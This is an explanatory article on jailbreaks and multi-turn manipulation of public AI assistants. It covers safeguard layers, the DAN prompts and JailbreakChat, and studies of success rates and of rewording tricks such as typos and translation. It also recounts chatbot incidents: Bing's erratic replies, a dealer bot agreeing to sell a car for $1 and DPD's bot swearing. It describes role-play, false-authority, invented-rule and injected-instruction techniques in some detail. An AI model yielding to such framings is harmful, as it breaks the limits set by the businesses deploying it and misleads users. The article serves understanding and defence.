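# Jailbreaks and gradual conversational manipulation of public AI assistants

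## How public AI assistants are guarded and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is user input that makes an AI assistant give output its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or a discount that a shop never authorised. The word comes from phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Users jailbreak an assistant with ordinary language.

Public AI assistants are chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each consists of a language model (a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives) and the filters and rules around it. The company that runs the model is the provider. A deploying company, such as a shop or airline, offers a provider's model to its own customers, usually as a customer-service bot. Users began sharing jailbreak prompts within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November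 2022. By 2024 researchers were documenting escalation across turns (a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply), in which a conversation moves toward prohibited output in small steps that each look acceptable alone.

A great many people could attempt a jailbreak. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) put ChatGPT at about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December. If one in a million of them attempted a jailbreak in a given week, that would be about 1,200 people. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data, October 2026) lists Gemini and Meta AI at a billion monthly users each by the companies' own counts, though Meta's dates from May 2025. Grok had 117 million in March 2026. Anthropic publishes no total for Claude, but the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated about 245 million monthly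 users in May. These numbers are rough. For example, Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million in the same month that Google announced 900 million.

### What the model reads before it replies

When a user sends a message, software combines it with other text before passing it to the model. The combined text, called the context, begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or the deploying company, for example that the assistant works for a shoe shop and may offer at most 10% off. The earlier messages and replies follow in order, and the new message comes last. The model reads the context and generates a reply piece by piece. On the next turn, the software assembles the context again, adding that reply and the user's next message.

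Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a test framework for jailbreaks that run over several turns, write this as

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $M$ is the model, and $r_t$ is its reply. The bar means "given", and $H_{t-1}$ is the history, the list of all earlier message-and-reply pairs $(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. At the third turn, the reply depends on $q_3$ and on $q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2$. The user wrote all three messages and, by choosing what to ask, prompted the model's two earlier replies. The formula omits the system prompt, which an outside attacker normally cannot see or edit.

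As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. Suppose the system prompt is 500 words long, each user message is 50 words and each reply is 200. After ten turns the history holds 2,500 words, so five-sixths of what the model reads before the next message is text that the user wrote or drew out. A model may well follow a short system prompt despite a long conversation, since longer text doesn't necessarily have more influence, but the user still has many opportunities to steer it.

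Suppose a customer asks the shoe shop's bot whether staff ever make exceptions on price, and the bot replies that they sometimes do. The customer asks which cases qualify, and the bot describes one. Only then does the customer claim to be such a case and ask for 40% off. By this point, two of the bot's own replies already support an exception. Zhang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which, by the time the request becomes explicit, the model may have accepted part of the framing or produced material that makes a refusal less likely. The earlier replies don't have to be harmful.

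### The layers of protection

The first safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests without any outside filter. Providers do not want the model to refuse whole topics, however. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says ChatGPT should refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but should still answer neutral questions asked for historical, educational or preventive reasons, leaving out operational detail. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes similar work on self-harm, where the company consulted ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would respond with some nuance instead of refusing to engage. Under rules like these, the right answer depends on the purpose of the request and the level of detail. The model has to infer the purpose from the context,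 most of which the user supplies.

Classifiers are separate models that score messages, replies or conversations for signs of prohibited content. An input classifier can stop a message before the main model answers it, while an output classifier checks the reply, which helps when the message looked innocent. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of harm, and builds them from versions of Claude. If a classifier detects that someone may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's software can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the reply. It stops Claude from responding at all only in a narrow set of cases.

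The main model already knows how to refuse, but a separate model used to detect jailbreaks can be updated faster. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a study of jailbreak detection over ten months of prompts. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more, whereas a provider can retrain a small classifier every week.

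The next safeguard is limits on accounts. Both companies can close an account, and Anthropic also issues warnings. OpenAI may also ban a person's other accounts, tries to detect new ones, and lets users appeal. These decisions can use account-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across all of a user's conversations instead of within one message or chat. Account limits matter more for someone who tries many phrasings until one works than for someone who succeeds on the first try, because the failed attempts can reveal the misuse.

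Human review is the slowest layer and handles only a small part of the traffic. At OpenAI, trained staff read flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because the company holds that automated systems can detect a signal without fully capturing intent. Reviewers may dismiss the case, find a violation, or pass it on for closer investigation. A violation can lead to an account ban. Neither company's description of its safeguards includes figures for how much each layer catches.

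### Who controls which layer

A provider controls everything described so far in its own app. When a shop builds a bot on the provider's model, the two companies share control. The provider still handles refusal training, runs its own classifiers, and can suspend the shop's access. The shop writes the system prompt, decides which data and tools the bot can access, chooses when staff take over a chat, and may add its own filters. The shop also handles its customers' accounts, because the provider typically sees the shop's traffic as a whole and may not know which customer sent which message.

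A company that deploys a provider's model cannot assume it gets every protection in the provider's own app. Anthropic, for example, says it checks images uploaded to its first-party products against databases of known child abuse material.

Preventing the unauthorized discount in the example is largely the shop's responsibility. Providers don't train models to treat 40% off a pair of shoes as dangerous, and a classifier looking for malware or weapons won't flag it. The 10% limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, which the model reads along with the other text in its context. A shop that wants certainty has to put the limit into the software that issues discount codes, where nothing a customer types can change it.

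### Exploit and payload

Many jailbreaks have two parts, which Piet and colleagues call the exploit, a phrase or passage that gets the model past its training, and the payload, the request the user wants answered. They write the full prompt as $x = e \,\|\, p$, meaning exploit $e$ joined to payload $p$. In the shoe shop, the exploit might be a fictional scene in which the pricing rules do not apply, and the payload would be the request for 40% off. The same scene might also work with a request for free shipping or a refund.

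A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. Once somebody has found the exploit, anyone can paste in a payload without understanding why the exploit works. A single-purpose jailbreak takes about as much effort to find but is no use to anyone with a different request. For this reason, Piet and colleagues believe that most of the jailbreaks people had used in practice up to then were universal.

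Defenders can also use the split between exploit and payload to test for jailbreaks. In a method that Piet and colleagues call active monitoring, software separates a suspected exploit from its payload and attaches the exploit to several other questions known to be harmful. It then sends each combination to a language model and checks the answers. If the exploit draws harmful replies to questions it was not written for, it is a jailbreak, even if its wording is unfamiliar.

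This works best when the whole attack is in one message, and Piet and colleagues excluded attacks over several turns from their study. The shoe-shop conversation has no passage to cut out and try elsewhere. The conversation history, including the bot's replies, serves as the exploit, and the opening questions are already about the discount.

### How prompt injection differs

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the attacker is usually a third party and the user may be the victim. Prompt injection happens when an assistant reads outside text for the user, such as a web page, an email or a product review, and follows instructions hidden in it. For example, a customer might ask a shopping assistant to summarise the reviews of a kettle, and one review might tell any AI that reads it to recommend a different brand. If the assistant obeys, the customer may never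 find out that a reviewer manipulated the answer.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both possible because instructions and the material to be processed reach the model as one stream of text, but they require different defences. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests indicated that people could use it to generate and distribute spam. The company prepared ways to detect such misuse and to switch the tool off for suspect accounts. It also added protections for users against prompt injection. Banning accounts deters spammers but doesn't stop prompt injection, because someone who hides instructions in a web page may not have an account.

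### Measuring attacks and filters

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains output judged harmful. Zhang and colleagues use 159 such requests from HarmBench, a standard public test set. An attack that got harmful output for 53 of them would have a success rate of 53/159, or 33%.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the shop's bot, asked for 40% off, replies that it would love to help and explains how discount codes work, but issues none. One judge calls this a failed attack. Another, scoring from one to five, might give it a three, and whether that counts as a success depends on the researchers' cut-off. The result can also depend on whether the judge receives only the last reply or the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues passed the same attack outputs to different judges and found that measured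 success changed substantially. The number of turns and retries allowed to the attacker also affects the success rate. Rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if the judges and the limits on turns and retries match, and often they do not.

Classifiers have two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier wrongly flags. For example, flagging 10 of 10,000 harmless messages is a rate of 0.1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, so missing 8 of 200 jailbreaks is a rate of 4%. A classifier gives each item a score, and the provider chooses the threshold score at which to act. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more harmless messages, so a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate.

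Piet and colleagues measured how many jailbreaks detectors missed when false positives were held at 1%. PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their data, active monitoring missed 4.1%, and a classifier that they kept retraining on its own labels missed 0.2%. Retraining mattered because jailbreaks change. The miss rate of a detector trained only on the first month of data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. All these figures assume an attacker who does not know about the detector or try to evade it, so they make the detectors look more effective than they would be against one who does.

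About one prompt in six in that dataset was a jailbreak, but the share in real traffic is surely far smaller. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent one message, and one message in 10,000 was a jailbreak, there would be 120,000 jailbreaks. A classifier with a 4% false negative rate would catch 115,200 of them and miss 4,800. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1.2 million harmless messages, so roughly ten flags in eleven would be mistakes. A provider that closed every flagged account would mostly be banning innocent users, which is a good reason to steer the reply first or have someone read the conversation.

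## 2022 to 2023: users find jailbreaks and share them online

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users got past its refusals the same day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their screenshots in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Some users asked for forbidden material as a scene in a story, a poem or a part for the model to act. Others said they were improving its filter, or needed examples of bad answers to make a safer system. One user got the model to suggest ways around its own rules. Some attempts failed, including one by a user who asked for details to make a novel accurate. Mowshowitz also noticed signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

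Earlier attacks on machine-learning systems usually took technical skill. An attacker might, for example, alter an image so slightly that a person would see no change but a program would mislabel it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) points out that anyone who could read and write could try to attack ChatGPT and tell from its reply whether the attack had worked. The paper cites an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people tried to jailbreak language models. Participants with no computing background succeeded, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

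### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known early jailbreak came from a 22-year-old college student, whom The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) identifies only as Walker. He had been reading a Reddit forum where people showed one another how to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl". His prompt told the model to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character that did not have to follow ChatGPT's rules. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. He posted it in December, and it rose to the top of the forum.

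Within days, some users found that DAN had started refusing certain questions, and they suspected that OpenAI had intervened. The company declined to comment on DAN, but its technology chief had said in December that it was updating the model every week. Reddit users changed the wording until the prompt worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on.

By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough to jailbreak it. A user called SessionGloomy then posted DAN 5.0, a prompt that gave the model 35 points, took some away whenever it dropped the character, and threatened that it would cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out the threat, but many reported that the prompt worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model was only predicting which words were most likely to come next. In a story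 where someone threatens a character, a likely continuation is that the character gives in.

Most of the evidence from these weeks consists of screenshots and users' own reports. People tend to post a jailbreak when it works, so a popular thread can make a prompt look more reliable than it is.

### JailbreakChat

Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, built JailbreakChat, a website that gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums along with his own. Metz (2023) reports in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that visitors could submit a jailbreak, try other people's, and vote each one up or down according to how well it worked. In his launch post on Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat* page, Albert also mentions a coloured "Jailbreak score" for every prompt. Newcomers could copy a highly rated exploit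 and add their own question without having to read through forum threads.

The prompts were good enough to attract researchers. Inie and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues took 78 prompts from the site, sorted them into ten patterns, and found that the prompts could consistently get past ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios.

However, a vote shows only that a prompt worked for somebody on some question on some date. One JailbreakChat prompt told the assistant to play an evil confidant, and it could get the original ChatGPT to cheerfully explain lock-picking, which it otherwise refused to do. By April 2023 the prompt seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, so its earlier votes were a poor guide to how well it would work on the new model.

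Users also had trouble telling whether OpenAI had blocked a particular prompt. Albert told VentureBeat in *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch* that jailbreaks usually lasted a while before anyone patched them, whereas DAN's users had reported failures within days. Both accounts may be right, because models normally generate text with some randomness. The same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so a few failures don't prove that OpenAI changed anything.

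OpenAI could read the site too, so anyone who posted a jailbreak helped other users and also gave the company an example to train against. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak messages and wrote that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". He was considering paying people to report weak spots.

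### A year of shared prompts

To measure the scale of this activity, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups joined through an invitation link), three websites and two existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. The researchers identified jailbreaks largely from the labels users had given their own posts. As a check, three people independently classified 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and their answers agreed almost perfectly.

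At least 803 accounts had shared a jailbreak. About 79% of them did so only once, which suggests that most contributors were amateurs. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. If none of those prompts overlap, 3.5% of the accounts supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts across three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved quickly from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out.

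The researchers looked for versions of the same prompt by comparing every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm sorted the linked prompts into 131 clusters. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and seven sources and lasted 208 days.

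DAN and its close variants formed the most widespread cluster. The earliest example in the data dates from 8 January 2023, although Walker had posted his prompt on r/ChatGPT in December 2022. The researchers' prompts from that forum begin only in February, so their collection, though large, doesn't reliably show where a jailbreak started.

Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, websites supplied more than 75% of them. The largest was FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site that contributed 405 jailbreaks over the year. JailbreakChat, which stopped updating after May, contributed 79. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so visitors could use it without pasting in anything. FlowGPT accounts for so much of the shift to websites that the shift may partly reflect the site's own growth.

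Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster took 109 days to get from Discord to a website and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a provider that watched only public sites would have seen it more than three months late. The Discord users sharing these prompts had explicitly asked one another not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

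### Role-play, false authority and invented rules

Many of these prompts use role-play. The user describes a character who would answer the question and asks the model to speak as that character. DAN is the simplest case. Other prompts set up a fictional world, or ask for two voices, one giving the assistant's normal reply and the other contradicting it. At the shoe shop, a customer might ask the bot to play a manager who always approves discounts, then ask for 40% off.

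Role-play is difficult to ban because many people use it harmlessly. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests for games and stories. A filter that blocked everything resembling a jailbreak would also block a user who wanted to play a detective.

A user invokes false authority by claiming some special status, for example that the assistant is in a developer mode or that the conversation is an approved exception to the assistant's usual ethics. A customer might tell the shoe shop's bot that head office has put it in staff mode. The bot can't verify this from the message alone, though the shop's software could check whether the customer has logged in as an employee.

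A user who invents rules tells the model that its old instructions no longer apply and gives it new ones. The new rules may forbid refusals, require the model to make up an answer when it doesn't know one, or impose a penalty, as DAN 5.0 did. The shoe shop's customer might say that the 10% limit expired yesterday and that the bot will lose a point for each refusal.

The second major cluster to emerge after DAN combined several of these framings. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 in the DAN cluster. Across the whole collection, jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. The researchers found only a weak correlation between length and success, which was not statistically significant, though users may have believed that longer prompts worked better.

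### How well the prompts worked

For their main test, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters, 55 in all. They combined each prompt with 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted, including fraud, malware and legal advice, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 55 × 30 × 13 × 5 = 107,250 samples. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. If the question was how to build a piece of malware and the model only explained what such malware was, the attack had failed.

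GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks raised the rate to 68.5% on average, and the most effective prompt raised it to 99.8%. The effect varied widely by subject. For illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. For political lobbying, the rate fell from 96.7% to 89.6%, because the model already answered most of those questions and some jailbreaks caused refusals. One prompt gave the model a character with a single purpose in life, and the character declined to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose.

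Five jailbreak prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, with the best succeeding 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% on ChatGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Popularity was a poor guide to how well a prompt worked. On GPT-3.5, 129 prompts from the smaller clusters succeeded 64.4% of the time, only slightly less than those from the large clusters, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers had suggested that some clusters spread widely because their prompts worked, but large clusters tend to have more authors and last longer whether or not their prompts are better.

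### OpenAI's update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates for the 55 prompts from the large clusters.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

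The June version made almost no difference. In November, about 71% of the prompts fell below a 10% success rate, including the ones that had worked best before. Without a jailbreak, the model still answered as many of the questions as before, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. It also refused when the researchers attached one of the blocked prompts to a harmless question, such as what one plus one is. It was evidently reacting to the jailbreak prompt, regardless of the question. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against known jailbreaks without announcing it.

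The researchers then reworded the prompts. Adding random typos to 1% of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, while typos in 5% raised it to 77.8% and typos in 10% raised it to 85.7%. Machine translation into Chinese and back raised it to 60%, and paraphrasing by a language model raised it to as much as 71.4%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original score.

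The strongest prompts recovered much more than the rest. After rewording, the average success rate never exceeded 38.8%, a little over half its March level. The update therefore made many of the shared prompts less effective even when reworded, though a patient user could still find one that worked. Three prompts from the smaller clusters succeeded more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

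In his post about the first jailbreaks, Mowshowitz had argued that users would always find a way to get a model to do anything it was capable of, however much the company adjusted its output. These results fit that view but can't prove it. They come from a 2023 model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and they show only that a defence based on recognising familiar wording is easy to get around. Researchers later used collections like this one to train detectors that work better on new wording.

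### Where new jailbreaks appeared in 2025

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) looked for jailbreaks posted on Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code), Twitter and security forums between January and May 2025. They used software to search posts for keywords and a language model to judge whether each post was relevant. Of the 198 prompts left after they removed duplicates, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from the forums.

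These shares show where the researchers found the prompts, which may not be where they were first written. The researchers planned to follow prompts from one platform to another but had only a single snapshot. They also didn't search prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT, so Discord's lead doesn't mean that the 2023 shift to websites had reversed.

They rewrote the prompts in 71 ways, including translation, emotional appeals and various kinds of code, and sent them to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Overall, 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. GPT-4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet the highest, 4.1%. Emotional appeals succeeded 4.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits.

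The low rates suggest that copying a jailbreak from a forum had become much less dependable than in 2023, but the size of the drop is harder to estimate. Shen and colleagues mostly tested prompts as users had written them, while the 2% is an average over 71 rewrites, some of which may have made a working prompt fail. Gasmi and colleagues also classed 45% of the replies as neutral, meaning that the model partly complied or gave an ambiguous answer. A more lenient judge would have counted some of those as successes. In a separate analysis of 22,152 tests, they report success rates of 11% for prompts they had scored as low risk and 17% for moderate risk. The success rate depends heavily on which tests are included, and even at 2%, somebody willing to try many times could still succeed.

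Jailbreaks also seemed less likely to transfer between companies' models. Only 12 of the 71 rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. Someone looking for a jailbreak in 2025 probably needed one made for their particular assistant. All nine models now have successors, so the individual rankings are out of date.

### Why people do it

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, while DAN was spreading. They began with the most active participants in public discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included researchers, security testers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Many made their attempts in their own time, and most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each.

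Most of them did it for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another asked for a fight between two fictional characters. The model instead wrote a scene in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, and the user liked that better. The same person challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers out of the model. Albert, who ran JailbreakChat, told Metz that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level of a video game.

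Curiosity was a common reason too. One interviewee would wonder whether the model might do something, start trying variations, and find that an hour or two had gone by. Others wanted to understand how the technology would affect their own lives.

Some users treated jailbreaking as creative work and the model as a new artistic medium. One, a former improvisational comedian, enjoyed the cycle of making something, publishing it and responding to the audience. Albert used jailbreaks to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway. ChatGPT would write these without a jailbreak, but he thought the jailbroken versions were closer to Hemingway's concise style.

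Some users also wanted recognition. SessionGloomy told Getahun that one aim of DAN 5.0 was to see how popular the post would be compared with other people's versions. Some of the people Inie and colleagues spoke to already tested models for a living, and at least one hoped to be hired to do it. Even professional testers picked up techniques from Twitter, because their existing methods were for systems that produced numbers rather than text.

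Many interviewees were worried about what AI could do. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's controls would fail against a clever opponent. Another had warned the owners of an illustrated children's story generator that users could manipulate it. When the owners tried the attack themselves, the site produced pictures of beheadings. People with this motive publish jailbreaks to put pressure on a company or to persuade others not to build something unsafe.

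Several DAN makers objected to the restrictions. Walker told Getahun that ChatGPT's filters were also blocking content that probably should have been allowed. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, agreed that OpenAI should take responsibility for its model but thought it had become too restrictive. Neither wanted to do away with filters altogether. The restrictions could certainly be frustrating: Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, needed a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. (It picked the wrong team.)

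None of the 28 people said they wanted to cause harm, but this tells us little about how common the motive is. Inie and colleagues sought out people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that few would admit to a crime in an interview. Other evidence shows that jailbreaks are at least marketed to criminals. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* described a subscription chatbot advertised to cybercriminals. According to the security researchers Todd cites, the service was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. It appeared in Google's search results, accepted cryptocurrency and offered five price tiers.

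A hobbyist who wants credit for a jailbreak has to publish it, and the provider can then find it. Someone who sells access to a jailbreak loses income once the provider blocks it, so they have a strong reason to keep it private. Studies of public posts probably miss much of what sellers do.

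## From 2023: public failures of search and customer-service chatbots

In February 2023, around the time DAN 5.0 appeared, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of testers. It soon produced replies Microsoft didn't want, some of them to users who weren't attempting a jailbreak. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from that month, describes a New York Times reporter who discussed psychology with the chatbot and asked about its inner desires. Bing replied that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. When a reporter from The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft, the chatbot came up with a story about controlling its developers' webcams.

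### Bing's turn limits

After a week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft explained that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Copying can reinforce itself because the model's replies become part of the context. If a user writes emotionally and the model answers in the same tone, its next reply has two emotional messages to match.

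Microsoft expected few people to run into this because it took a lot of prompting, but some testers had chatted for two hours at a stretch. In a later post, *The new Bing and Edge*, the company said its internal testing didn't typically produce chats that long.

A week and a half after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

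Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and in March to 20 and 200. On 1 June they reached 30 and 300, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model had sometimes confused its own answers with search results and users' questions, so Microsoft added tags showing who had said what. The trouble had started in conversations shorter than 20 turns, which suggests that by March Microsoft was relying more on changes like this than on the limit.

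In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) still listed the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift", alongside classifiers and the system prompt. By then the company was also testing the chatbot in simulated conversations. Staff wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies, and a second chatbot played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the results, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels agreed well with human reviewers' labels.

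Microsoft kept the turn limit in a later edition of the document, after renaming the product Copilot in Bing. Microsoft (2026) mentions no such limit in its November transparency note for Copilot, although one may still exist. According to the note, classifiers check each message together with the conversation history, and Copilot may remind people to take a break after a long session.

A turn limit keeps the conversation history short. With a limit of five turns, at most four earlier exchanges can influence a reply, so a conversation has little room to drift and an attack that needs ten steps can't finish. The limit doesn't stop a jailbreak that fits in one message, as DAN did. A user can also open a new conversation and paste in a summary of the old one. Even the strictest version of Microsoft's limits allowed ten full-length conversations a day, or 50 attempts of one message each.

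Turn limits also hinder people with a good reason to continue, such as someone working through a long piece of code. Providers have since allowed longer conversations, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 found that long chats could still become unsafe without a deliberate attack.

### The one-dollar Chevrolet

People needed no more than five turns to trick a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in December 2023. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the episode to Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, California. He noticed a chat window "powered by ChatGPT" and, to see how general it was, asked it to write a computer program, which it did. White posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon, and hours later somebody copied them to X, where they went viral.

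Other people then tried to get the bot to work against the dealer. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1* describes how Chris Bakke, a developer, told the bot to end every reply by saying it was a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, an SUV with a starting list price of $58,195, and the bot accepted. His instruction was already in the context when he made the offer, and the bot followed it as though it had come from the dealer. Colombia One, a news site, reports that his post about the exchange got more than 20 million views.

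Fullpath, the company that had built the bot, found out the day after White's visit, when an automatic alert flagged unusual traffic on the dealer's site. An employee spotted one of the posts moments later. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that users then got the bot to make overly generous offers again. One user told it to give a well-known executive anything he wanted for free, then claimed to be that executive. Fullpath took the bot off the dealer's site, and the dealership honoured none of the offers.

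In a statement reprinted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted more than 3,000 attempts over the weekend and said the bot had thwarted every one. The screenshots contradict this, unless the company meant only attempts to extract dealership data, which it said the bot never shared. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, more believably told Business Insider that far more attempts had failed than succeeded. Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often insisted on talking about cars.

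If ten of the 3,000 attempts had worked, the success rate would have been about 0.3%. That would look like a good result for the bot in a laboratory test, but the public mostly saw the attempts that worked. Fullpath released an update that identified and banned pranksters, and the company now had a record of thousands of ways people might try to abuse the bot.

### DPD's parcel bot

A month later, a customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to criticize the company with much less effort. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that Ashley Beauchamp found the bot useless at answering queries and asked it for a poem about how terrible the company was, which it wrote. He then asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate its hatred, and it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. It also swore at him. One post about the exchange drew 800,000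 views in 24 hours.

DPD immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. It blamed a system update from the day before and said it had used AI in the chat successfully for years. If this is right, a routine update undid restrictions that had been working, and the company's checks missed the mistake before a customer found it. Customers with a tracking number could still reach staff by phone or WhatsApp, so DPD could switch off the AI without cutting off support.

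### Who is liable for what a bot says

Neither bot did its company much harm beyond embarrassment, but Air Canada had to pay compensation over a chatbot that nobody had manipulated. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother when the airline's chatbot suggested applying for a bereavement fare retroactively, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused the claim.

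The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, a law firm's summary, adds that the bot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline still lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate. The tribunal handles small claims in one Canadian province, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow its ruling, but its reasoning doesn't depend on how the bot worked.

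Bakke would have had a much weaker case than Moffatt, who had believed what the bot said. Bakke had dictated the words that made his offer sound binding, and no dealer would have accepted his price for the car. Business Insider noted at the time that the deal was not legally binding.

Many disputes would fall between the two. One customer of the shoe shop might honestly ask whether an exception to the 10% limit applies to them, while another might invent a reason to qualify. If the bot offers both 40% off, their conversations may look almost the same. The price is low but believable, and the shop would have to show that the second customer had lied.

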